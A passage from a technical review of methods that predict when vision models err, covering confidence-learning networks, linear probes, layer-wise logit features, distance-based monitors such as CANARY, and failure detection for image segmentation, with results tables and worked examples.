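| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.351 | 0.385 | 0.359 | 0.459 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.482 | 0.439 | 0.433 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.454 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.668 | 0.737 |
| CamVid | 0.485 | 0.494 | 0.204 | 0.505 |

ConfidNet comes first in every row, but its lead over MSP is large only on MNIST, where the convolutional network gets only about 90 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, MSP accepts 5 of these errors and ConfidNet accepts 3. On the other datasets, ConfidNet's lead in AUPRC is between 0.017 and 0.046.

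Later tests have been less favourable. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, reproduced the CIFAR-10 result, then tested on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Training on TCP gave AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.66 across four combinations of monitor and classifier. They attribute this to overfitting, since right answers far outnumber wrong ones in the training data. Their own loss function, which directly pushes the two groups apart, reached 0.64 to 0.74. Their main ImageNet comparison omits MSP, so it doesn't show whether either monitor improves on it.

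Luo and colleagues also report that the TCP monitor recognised none of the errors on ImageNet. This is weak evidence that the monitor detects errors poorly, because they counted an error as recognised only if the estimated TCP was at or below 1/K, which is 0.001 for 1,000 classes. By the same rule, the monitor also recognised none of the errors on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 0.921.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reported a broad benchmark in which ConfidNet beat MSP on some datasets but did far worse on wildlife photographs. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no consistent advantage for ConfidNet on medical images. Some newer designs have dropped the TCP target. For example, *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trains directly on right/wrong labels and gives more weight to the rarer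 label.

### Linear probes for correctness

The simplest trained monitor is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of one layer's features. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to measure how well the successive layers of a convolutional network separate image classes, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) recounts. A probe for correctness separates the base model's right answers from its wrong ones instead:

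P(error) = σ(b + Σ_i w_i (h_i − μ_i)/s_i)

Here h_i is the i-th feature, μ_i and s_i are its mean and standard deviation in the training data, and w_i and b are the learned weights and offset. σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the pooled-feature monitors for detectors.

If a linear probe predicts errors on new images, then a weighted sum of the layer's features carries information about whether the classifier is correct. Right and wrong answers have different average positions along some direction in the feature space. Because such a simple probe can compute little on its own, its success mostly reflects how the layer represents the images.

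A probe can predict a classifier's errors from its features even if the classifier does not *use* that information. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, tests separately whether the model uses the information by intervening on the model. A probe can also succeed when the features contain no sign of the particular mistake. Suppose half the images show buses, which the classifier gets wrong 2% of the time, and half show terriers, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. A probe that only distinguishes terriers from buses has an AUROC of 0.79, even though it cannot tell a misclassified terrier from a correctly classified one. Testing the probe within each predicted class would reveal this.

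A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the layer may lack the information or hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of vision models that answer without relying on the image, compares linear probes with small two-layer networks to help distinguish these cases. If the networks performed clearly better, that would suggest the layer holds the information in a nonlinear form.

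*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a two-layer network was no better than a linear probe at predicting a language model's errors on mathematics problems. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.955 and the network 0.944, although the comparison used a sample of only 100. Probes trained on mathematics fell to 0.54–0.55 on commonsense questions, compared with 0.63–0.69 for probes trained on those questions. The direction that separates right from wrong answers in one domain may therefore be of little use in another.

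### LogitDynamics: following the class scores through the layers

*LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026) uses information about how the network arrived at its answer, which a probe on one layer does not capture. Its base model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches, processes each patch as a token, and collects information about the whole image in an extra summary token. The final state of this token determines the label.

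Beigelman and Freiman freeze the transformer and train a linear head on the summary token at each of the last L layers. Each head predicts the image's class as if the network ended at that layer. They then take the logit of the class the transformer finally predicts, and the K highest logits among the other classes, from each head and from the transformer's own final output. With L = 5 and K = 3, this gives 6 outputs × 4 logits = 24 numbers. A simpler technique, the logit lens, applies the final head to earlier layers; *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it on image classifiers.

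They add seven measures of how much the leading classes change from layer to layer. If c_ℓ is the top class at position ℓ, and position L + 1 is the final output, two of these measures are:

- switch rate = (number of positions where c_ℓ ≠ c_{ℓ+1}) / L
- commitment depth = (ℓ* − 1) / L, where ℓ* is the first position from which the top class stays the same until the end

The table works these out for three images, using five layers and the final output.

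| Top class in layers 1 to 5 | Final output | Switch rate | Commitment depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, dog, dog, dog, dog | dog | 0/5 = 0 | (1 − 1)/5 = 0 |
| cat, dog, dog, cat, dog | dog | 3/5 = 0.6 | (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8 |
| cat, cat, cat, cat, cat | dog | 1/5 = 0.2 | (6 − 1)/5 = 1 |

In the last row, the top class changes only once, but as late as possible, so the switch rate is low and the commitment depth is at its maximum.

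Four other measures are the number of different classes that reach the top position, the number that enter the top K, how often the most common top class appears, and the entropy of the top classes, which shows how evenly the top positions are spread over classes. The seventh measures the overlap between the top-K classes of neighbouring layers. If one layer gives dog a weight of 0.7 and cat 0.3, and the next gives dog 0.6 and fox 0.4, the shared weight I is 0.6 and the similarity is I/(2 − I) = 0.43.

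A linear classifier then uses all these numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong. If all layers agree on a wrong answer, it looks stable by all seven measures, so the monitor can detect the error only through the logits.

### Results on three datasets

Beigelman and Freiman compared LogitDynamics with several scores based on the final logits, including the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. "Top-K logits" is a linear classifier trained only on the highest final logits. They also compared it with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from typical examples of each class, and ACT-ViT, a small transformer that takes the activations of all layers and tokens as input and was originally designed to detect false statements by language models. The table gives each method's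 AUPRC and the base model's error rate, which is the AUPRC that guessing would reach.

| Monitor | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (error rate) | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
| Maximum logit | 0.540 | 0.368 | 0.697 |
| Entropy | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Margin | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Energy score | 0.417 | 0.358 | 0.654 |
| Top-K logits | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.324 | 0.106 | 0.495 |
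| ACT-ViT | 0.539 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Linear probe | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

LogitDynamics clearly outperforms the top final logits on ImageNet, scoring 0.036 higher, but scores 0.005 lower than they do on Places365, a set of scene photographs. On CIFAR-100 it scores 0.023 higher than the margin, but the test set has 1,500 images with only about 104 errors, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The comparison does not include MSP.

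Access to earlier layers may not be the only reason for the ImageNet result. The extra heads were trained on about 34,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is not normally used to train ImageNet classifiers. The head on the last layer is therefore a second classifier trained on new data, and its disagreements with the original could reveal errors even without the earlier layers. Testing a version with only that extra head would show how much the other heads contribute, but Beigelman and Freiman do not report that result separately.

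The paper reports that adding the seven instability measures lowers the AUPRC by 0.011 on average when the monitor is trained and tested on the same dataset, and raises it by 0.016 when the datasets differ. The layer-by-layer logits therefore account for the gains in the table.

LogitDynamics loses the least performance when moved to another dataset, while the linear probe and ACT-ViT get much worse. One reason may be that the score of the strongest competing class has the same meaning across datasets, while a direction in the embedding can be tied to particular classes. The transfer is only partial, though, because Beigelman and Freiman keep only the final error predictor and retrain the layer heads on labelled images from the new dataset, which could also be used to train a new error predictor.

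### Why raw embeddings do worse

The linear probe scores below the top final logits by 0.068 on ImageNet, 0.111 on CIFAR-100 and 0.155 on Places365. Too little training data is a likely cause. The summary token has 1,024 features, but after the splits the CIFAR-100 error predictor learns from only about 132 errors. ACT-ViT, which has far more inputs, scores only 0.174 on CIFAR-100, well below the linear probe, as one would expect from overfitting.

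But sample size cannot fully explain the gap, which is widest on Places365, the dataset with the most errors. If the probe used the same splits as LogitDynamics, it had about 1,300 errors to learn from on ImageNet and 2,070 on Places365.

Missing information is an unlikely cause if the probe reads the last layer. The classifier computes its logits from the final embedding, so the embedding contains all the information in the logits. Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that even computing logits from features need not lose information, but reducing the logits to a single top probability does. An earlier layer could still lack some information, and Beigelman and Freiman do not specify which layer they probed.

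The problem is more likely the form of the information. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs "cat" when a feature z is negative and "dog" when it is positive. Its errors cluster around z = 0, with correct answers on both sides. A linear probe's error estimate can only rise or fall steadily as z increases, so it cannot peak in the middle. The absolute value |z| would easily separate errors from correct answers. Sorting the logits helps in a similar way when there are many classes, because the gap between the top two scores is small near any boundary. The top-K monitor receives sorted inputs, while a monitor on raw embeddings would have to learn every boundary from examples of errors. A nonlinear network could do that in principle, but it would need many more examples.

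To test this, researchers could add the embedding to the top-K logits and train linear and nonlinear monitors on increasing numbers of errors. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment of this kind, with a negative result. On CIFAR-10, a combination of MSP and entropy had an AUROC of 0.924. Adding the distance between an image's embedding and the centre of its predicted class lowered the AUROC to 0.881. The three-part combination was fitted to 1,000 images with 76 errors, but it had only three weights and an offset, so ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation. Gogulapati suggests that the training objective may matter, because logistic regression fits probabilities rather than the ranking that AUROC measures. The experiment covers one network and one training run.

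*Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) also found that learned monitors predicted errors less well than the model's own confidence. It tested both while gradually hiding the parts of an image needed to answer a question. When the system answered only the half of the questions rated most reliable, 27.3% of its answers were wrong using the model's own confidence for the ratings and 35.9% using the learned monitors.

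Internal features predicted errors much better than outputs did in VGGT, a model that reconstructs 3D geometry from photographs. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026), a probe on these features predicted failures on pairs of images with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.797 for VGGT's own confidence and 0.777 for a predictor trained on all its outputs. One possible reason for the difference from classifiers is that a classifier scores every possible answer, so its output already shows how close the alternatives were. VGGT outputs only one reconstruction with a confidence estimate, and evidence for other reconstructions may remain only in its features.

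## Distance from examples the model got right

A trained monitor needs examples of the base model's errors, and a good model makes few of them. Developers can instead run the base model on labelled images, store the embeddings of only those it got right, and treat a new input as suspect if its embedding is far from the stored ones. TRIM's nearest-neighbour baseline worked this way and had no trained weights.

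### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

The simplest measure is the straight-line distance from the average stored embedding, but features vary much more in some directions than in others. *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

D(v) = √[(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the stored embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each feature's deviation from the mean by that feature's standard deviation before combining the results. Lee and colleagues applied this distance to network features in 2018, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*.

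The *k-nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance to the k-th closest stored embedding. It uses no mean or covariance, so it makes no assumption about the shape of the data.

Suppose a classifier has correctly recognised four cars. The two seen from the front have embeddings (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), and the two seen from the side have embeddings (4, 1) and (4, −1). The mean embedding is (0, 0). The two features have variances of 16 and 1 and are uncorrelated, so D = √(x²/16 + y²). The table compares three new images, using k = 2.

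| New embedding | Straight-line distance from mean | Mahalanobis distance | Second-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.12 |

The first two images are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the second deviates in a direction in which the stored cars hardly vary, so both of the other measures place it farther away. Those two measures conflict on the third image, which has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 because it lies exactly at the mean, even though it resembles none of the stored cars.

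The two methods also need different resources. With 768 features, the covariance method has to estimate 295,296 distinct matrix entries, while the neighbour method has to store every embedding and search through them. Either method can use all stored examples or only those of the class the model predicted. Using only the predicted class tests more directly for errors, because a ship that the model labels "plane" may have features that are ordinary for a ship but unusual for a plane.

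### Storing on/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early monitor of this type. It records only which neurons in a ReLU layer near the output are active, writing 1 for a positive activation and 0 otherwise. For each class, it stores the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly.

In use, the monitor compares the new pattern with those stored for the predicted class. It raises an alarm if the new pattern differs from every stored one in more than γ neurons. For example, if the only stored pattern were 10110, a new pattern of 10011 would differ from it in two places and raise an alarm at γ = 1 but not at γ = 2. The researchers stored the patterns in binary decision diagrams, a compact format that makes the check fast but becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they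 proposed monitoring only the neurons that most influence the predicted class.

They tested the monitor on a network that misclassified 1.19% of handwritten digits in the MNIST validation set. The last column of the table is calculated here from their other figures.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
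| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at γ = 2 the monitor raises no alarm 99.4% of the time and nearly a third of its alarms are justified. But at that setting it misses five out of six errors. For German road signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign, and at γ = 3 more than half of its alarms were justified. That result is very uncertain, because the published percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 240 images, in which 6 of 11 alarms were justified.

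The method guarantees that whenever it raises an alarm, the pattern differs from every pattern in the stored set by more than γ neurons. The researchers argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify than one with a statistical claim, which might not hold on real roads. But the guarantee covers only whether the pattern is novel, and on MNIST at least two thirds of the novel patterns belonged to correct answers.

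### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues make this a general objection to monitors that look for unusual inputs. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs it answers correctly. Even a monitor that detects unusual inputs perfectly would reject some inputs within the scope and accept some ordinary inputs outside it.

In their example with brightened photographs, a ResNet-34 classifier was right on 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images, 80.4% after a brightness change of factor 2, and 37.9% at factor 4. Given 1,000 originals and 1,000 images at factor 2, a monitor that perfectly separates the two groups would flag all the brightened images, which contain 196 errors and 804 correct answers, and miss the 63 errors among the originals. It would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting brightened images, but as an error monitor it would have a precision of 20%, a recall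 of 76% and a false alarm rate of 46%. At factor 4, its precision would be 62%, so the same perfect detector can be a poor or a fairly good error monitor depending on how much the change reduces the classifier's accuracy.

When an image shows a class that the model does not know, every answer is wrong, so a monitor that flags the image as unusual also correctly flags an error. The monitor can still miss ordinary images that the model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors and concluded that good results at detecting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the best monitor for detecting errors. They also found that removing misclassified images from the stored examples improves monitors. A misclassified ship probably has features unlike those of other ships, and keeping it would make the monitor more likely to accept such features.

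*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing, repeats the objection and widens the definition of scope to inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. Otherwise, almost no input would be in scope for a model that estimates a position, because its output is hardly ever exactly right.

### Distance from a clean-image prototype

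Some monitors are designed to measure unusual conditions. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built one that measures how much blur, noise, compression and similar effects have degraded an image. They attached a small network to several backbone layers of an object detector and trained it on artificially degraded photographs to produce similar embeddings for different photographs with the same degradation, and different embeddings when the degradations differed. The embedding therefore reflects an image's degradation more than its content.

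The average embedding of clean training images serves as a "pristine" prototype μ. Every embedding z is scaled to length 1, and the alarm score is

S = 1 − z·μ

If μ also has length 1, this distance is 0 when the embedding points in the same direction as the prototype and 0.5 when the angle between them is 60°. Developers choose the threshold by deciding how many clean images they are willing to flag.

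The table shows the AUROC for telling clean COCO photographs from degraded ones. The last three scores use features from the YOLOv10 detector, while the confidence score comes from RetinaNet.

| Score | Mildest degradation | Strongest degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection confidence | 0.529 | 0.777 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.629 | 0.746 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.659 | 0.789 |
| Distance from prototype | 0.886 | 0.971 |

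Only the last method was trained on degraded images, so the comparison favours it, although the test used different degradations from the training. The detector's own training may also explain the gap, because it rewards features that stay the same when the image gets slightly noisy. On real fog, rain and snow, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.91, and adding artificial weather to the training raised it to between 0.72 and 0.97.

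These AUROCs do not measure how well the score identifies the detector's errors. But the detectors lost accuracy as the degradation increased, so a high score is a reasonable warning about a batch of images. Becker and colleagues state that the score does not directly estimate whether the output for a single image is correct. They suggest using it to decide when to take another picture, clean up the image or switch to a different model.

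### A Gaussian for each class in CLIP

CLIP is a vision-language model that converts images and text into embeddings in a shared space. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a husky" and chooses the closest one. This lets it use a new list of classes without training images for them. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) added a monitor that compares the image with other images instead of with phrases.

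They collect the embeddings of labelled training images, reduce them to 128 dimensions and fit a Gaussian distribution to each class, with its own mean and covariance. For a new image, they compute the density of each class's Gaussian at the image's embedding. The score s_d is the density for CLIP's chosen class divided by the sum of the densities for all classes. They average it with CLIP's own top probability p_max:

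uncertainty = 1 − (p_max + s_d)/2

If CLIP is 90% confident but the chosen class accounts for only 10% of the total density, the uncertainty is 0.5.

The reduction to 128 dimensions uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. A Gaussian divides the deviation in each direction by the spread in that direction, so a direction with almost no spread can dominate the result. Dropping such directions raised the AUROC of the Gaussian part from 0.825 to 0.877 on ImageNet and from 0.848 to 0.932 on food photographs, but slightly lowered it on flowers and textures.

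These are the results for one version of CLIP, in order of its accuracy.

| Dataset | CLIP's accuracy | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 36.0% | 0.633 | 0.964 |
| DTD (textures) | 42.9% | 0.770 | 0.911 |
| ImageNet | 62.0% | 0.807 | 0.875 |
| Flowers102 | 63.8% | 0.863 | 0.976 |
| Food101 | 81.2% | 0.871 | 0.926 |

These gains are far larger than those of most monitors for ordinary classifiers, but s_d, besides measuring distance, is exactly the probability that a second classifier, built from the Gaussians with equal prior probabilities for all classes, would give to CLIP's answer. Unlike CLIP, this second classifier has learned from labelled images of the kind being classified. The gain is largest on satellite images, where CLIP is wrong most of the time, and smallest on food, where it is usually right. The old objection to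 trained monitors is therefore strong here, since a user with enough labelled satellite images to build the monitor might do better to classify with the Gaussians instead of CLIP.

The advantage also depends on new images resembling the labelled ones. The researchers built the Gaussians from ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. CLIP's top probability had an AUROC of 0.761 there, compared with only 0.688 for the combined score.

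### What the softmax already contains

For an ordinary classifier, the distance is based on the same training data as the prediction, so it adds less information. Shin and Kim's monitor, CANARY, came from an attempt to find which part of the distance is still useful alongside the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

They begin with a geometric argument. MSP is a function s of the final embedding φ, and for a small change δ in the embedding,

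s(φ + δ) ≈ s(φ) + ∇s·δ

where the gradient ∇s is the direction in which MSP rises fastest. A change perpendicular to the gradient has almost no effect. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so around any given image MSP responds to one direction and ignores the 767 perpendicular to it. Suppose a two-class model bases its decision only on the first of two features. It would give embeddings (2, 0) and (2, 50) the same confidence, even if no training image had ever had a second feature above 3.

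The same argument applies to any single-number score, including CANARY's. This shows that MSP could miss something, but not that the directions it ignores contain signs of error. Shin and Kim accept that the argument gives only a necessary condition, and rely on experiments for the rest.

Plain distances did badly in those experiments. Across 77 tests with altered or unfamiliar images, MSP had an average AUROC of 0.854 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.494 for nearest neighbours and 0.423 for Mahalanobis distance. On another network, ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.807, still below MSP's 0.853.

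A weak score can still be useful if it catches errors that MSP misses, so the researchers also combined distances with MSP. On ViT-B/16, measuring an image's distance to examples of its predicted class instead of to all examples raised the distance's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. Adding MSP shrank this advantage to about 0.2 points, an effect the researchers call *conditional redundancy*. Training a classifier spreads the classes out along the directions that its last layer uses. An image between two classes is then far from typical examples of either, and its MSP is low for the same reason, so the distance mostly repeats information already in the softmax output.

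On ImageNet-A, distance from examples of the predicted class improved on MSP for every network. Distance from all examples helped less, and it did worse than MSP for ViT-B/16.

### How CANARY computes its score

CANARY uses only training images that the classifier got right and works in four steps.

1. *Remove the main directions.* PCA finds the 512 directions in which the stored embeddings vary most. CANARY subtracts the mean from an embedding and removes its components along these directions. With V holding the 512 directions as columns, the residual is r = (I − VVᵀ)(φ − μ). For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions.
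2. *Measure the distance.* CANARY finds the distance d from the new residual to its 100th-nearest neighbour among stored residuals of the predicted class.
3. *Convert to percentiles.* The distance score s_r is the share of correctly classified validation images with a distance greater than d. If only 2% have a greater distance, s_r is 0.02. MSP goes through the same conversion to give s_m, so that a high value means "typical of a correct answer" on both scales.
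4. *Combine the two.* The final score is S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, and a low value is a warning.

The weight w comes from labelled validation images with no distribution shift. It was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for another network, EfficientNet-B4. Two invented images show why this difference matters.

| Image | s_m | s_r | S at w = 0.70 | S at w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident but far from its class | 0.60 | 0.02 | −1.53 | −0.68 |
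| B: less confident but typical | 0.30 | 0.50 | −1.05 | −1.18 |

At 0.70, the distance reverses the MSP order and makes image A the more suspect of the two, while at 0.95 the order is the same as with MSP alone.

CANARY needs no gradient-based training, but it needs the labelled training set and a labelled validation set. For ImageNet and ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take about 0.6 GB, and scoring an image takes about 50 microseconds on a graphics card.

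Shin and Kim chose neighbour distance over a Gaussian model because the distribution of the residuals differs between networks. The residuals are close to Gaussian in ViT-B/16, but extreme values are much more common in four other networks. Neighbour distance was the best estimator for those four and within 0.006 of the best for the rest.

The first step, removing directions with PCA, seems to matter much less than the argument for it suggests. Removing anywhere from none to 90% of the directions changed the combined AUROC by at most 0.0021. On Swin-B, where CANARY gains 0.0079 over MSP, removing 512 directions instead of none made a difference of less than 0.001, so most of that gain must come from the neighbour distance within the predicted class. The researchers explain that MSP makes the extra information redundant whether or not PCA has removed it. The main practical benefit of the PCA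 step is that it leaves fewer numbers to store and search.

### 385 tests with small gains

The main test covers five networks, each under 77 conditions. Seventy-five of the conditions come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to ImageNet's validation photographs. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. CANARY matched or beat MSP on AUROC in 379 of the 385 cases, and its largest loss was 0.0002. It matched or beat MSP in 382 cases on excess AURC, another measure of how well a score ranks answers.

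| Network | Weight w | MSP, average AUROC | CANARY, average AUROC | Average gain, points | Gain on ImageNet-R, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.88 | 2.80 |

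An extra 0.88 points means that, out of 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, CANARY puts 88 more in the right order than MSP does. For ViT-B/16, it puts 8 more in the right order, and few users would notice either difference.

The consistency of the improvement is more impressive than its size, but much of it comes from the design. A score that is 95% MSP cannot easily do much better or worse than MSP. The 385 cases are also far from independent, since 375 of them are corrupted versions of the same photographs, and clean copies of those photographs were used to set the weight and the percentiles. Still, other methods that combine or replace MSP had much larger losses in the same tests. TrustScore, which compares distances to different classes, fell as much as 0.133 below MSP, and SIRC, which combines MSP with the overall size of a residual, fell as much as 0.039 below it. Avoiding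 such large losses is a real advantage for someone who already uses MSP and wants an addition that does no harm.

CANARY's gains tend to be larger where MSP is weaker, a pattern that Shin and Kim call the headroom law. To check whether the type of network alone explains this, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same architecture and initial training but different fine-tuning. On clean images, CANARY gained 0.08 points on the version where MSP had an AUROC of 0.8783, and 0.42 points on the version where it had 0.8651. This rules out architecture as the only explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of MSP's quality, because fine-tuning also changes the features from which CANARY computes its distances. The comparison also involves only two models.

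On CIFAR-100, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 136 of 150 tests, with average gains of 0.45 and 0.11 points on two networks. On ViT-L/16, a larger version of ViT-B/16, it did so in 66 of 77 tests. All the losses were tiny, at most 0.0005.

CANARY cannot detect an error when an image's features are typical of the wrong class. If the embedding of a wolf image resembles those of correctly classified huskies, its residual is close to theirs and its MSP is probably high too. Guérin and colleagues raised this kind of ordinary-looking error in their objection, and storing more correctly classified huskies would not help detect it.

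Shin and Kim suggest adding other signals, such as the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and their results give this idea some support. Used without MSP, a boundary-based score called fDBD beat both CANARY and MSP on ImageNet-R for all five networks. On ViT-B/16, its AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.829 for CANARY. Because it beat MSP, fDBD seems to contain information that the softmax output lacks, at least under this kind of shift. On the corrupted photographs, it was worse than MSP on average for every network, and nobody can know in advance which kind of image a deployed classifier will receive.

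## Segmentation, depth, localisation and vision-language models

A classifier gives one answer per image, so its monitor needs only one score. A segmentation network gives an answer for every pixel, and a robot that finds its position by camera combines hundreds of measurements into one estimate. A vision-language model may write a sentence with several claims, some true and some false. Designers have to decide what counts as one error for each kind of output before they can train a monitor to predict it.

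### Error maps and whole-image scores

For segmentation, the most direct target is an error map, with a 1 at each pixel where the predicted class differs from the true class and a 0 elsewhere. The map requires no matching of boxes to objects, and it also covers missed objects. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, the map marks the pedestrian's pixels as errors.

A monitor can instead predict one number for the whole image, usually its mean IoU. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), which concerns a network that segments pictures of Mars, gives the formula for a single image:

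mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c TP_c / (TP_c + FP_c + FN_c)

C is the number of classes. TP_c is the number of pixels correctly labelled as class c, FP_c is the number wrongly labelled as class c, and FN_c is the number of class c pixels given another label. Medical researchers often use the Dice score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which ranks masks in the same order as IoU but gives higher values. If a predicted mask covers 100 pixels, 80 of them on a 140-pixel tumour, the IoU is 80/160 = 0.5 and the Dice score is 160/240 = 0.67.

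*Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling* (2025) describes a network that predicts the Dice score from the image, the predicted mask and a map of the segmenter's uncertainty. The network uses nothing from the segmenter's intermediate layers. It is trained on the same images as the segmenter, so its training data probably contains few bad masks.

An error map can also give the whole-image score. *SegAssess* (2025) classifies every pixel as a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative, and the IoU can be calculated from the counts. With a single foreground class, a plain error map is enough, because a wrong pixel inside the predicted mask must be a false positive and one outside it a false negative. With 19 classes it isn't, because a wrong pixel labelled "road" is a false positive for road, but the map doesn't show which class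 the pixel belongs to, so that class's false negative can't be counted.

Four-category maps are hard to learn because correct pixels far outnumber wrong ones. *SegAssess* also notes that masks drawn by people tend to contain different errors from those produced by models. People more often leave out or misplace whole objects, partly because many of their masks come from old inventory data. A monitor trained on one source of masks may therefore do badly on the other.

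Averaging the error map gives a whole-image score, but it is a poor measure of how serious the errors are. Suppose two images have a million pixels each. In the first, the segmenter missed a pedestrian, and the monitor gives those 2,000 pixels an error probability of 0.9 and the rest 0. In the second, the segmenter found everything but drew blurry outlines, and the monitor gives 20,000 outline pixels a probability of 0.3 and the rest 0. The average is 0.0018 for the first image and 0.006 for the second, so the second scores worse even though its errors are harmless. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the way researchers combined pixel confidences strongly affected how well they found failed cases. It adds that a hospital can't use either pixel confidences or whole-image scores to determine how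 much of an image a doctor should check, or what share of the errors the doctor would then miss.

Scores for a single structure cannot be computed when the network misses the structure entirely, because there is no predicted region to score. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tests whether uncertainty can reveal badly segmented structures in CT and MRI scans, with failure defined as a Dice score below 0.7 (an IoU below 0.54). The researchers left entirely missed structures out of the detection metrics and counted them separately as undetectable failures.

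*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) measures the distance between embeddings from a separate, frozen general-purpose encoder. One version pools only the image patches that overlap the predicted mask and weights each patch by its overlap, so a small tumour isn't lost in the average of the whole slice. But the method has the same gap, because it skips slices where the predicted mask covers 10 pixels or fewer, and a completely missed tumour therefore produces no embedding.

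### FSNet and the segmenter's own features

Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *FSNet*, built a monitor that predicts an error map partly from the segmenter's internal features. The segmenter's encoder turns the image into a coarse grid of features e, and its decoder turns the grid into a logit for each class at each pixel. The monitor joins e to the outputs of two encoders of its own:

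z = f₁ ⊕ f₂ ⊕ e

The first encoder produces f₁ from the image and a learned one-channel summary of the logits. The second produces f₂ from three maps of each pixel's top probability, entropy and predicted class. Both encoders are ResNet-18 networks. A decoder then enlarges z into a map with an error score for each pixel.

FSNet trains its monitor jointly with the segmenter, whereas most monitors keep the base model frozen. The researchers first train the segmenter alone for 20,000 steps, then train both networks together for another 10,000 on the sum of their losses. The monitor uses all of the segmenter's training images, because holding back the usual 20% would leave it with too little data. The researchers report that this works better than using a random fifth of the images. In both versions, however, the monitor learns from images that also trained the segmenter, so the comparison tests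 the amount of data and doesn't show whether new images would be better. Memorisation may have been a smaller problem than usual because the segmenters were weak. Their mean IoU on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from European cities, was only 30% and 33%, so they probably made plenty of errors on their training images as well.

The researchers trained everything on Cityscapes and tested it there and on two other sets of street scenes. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong pixels, averaged over classes. SynthCP redraws the image from the predicted labels and compares the result with the original.

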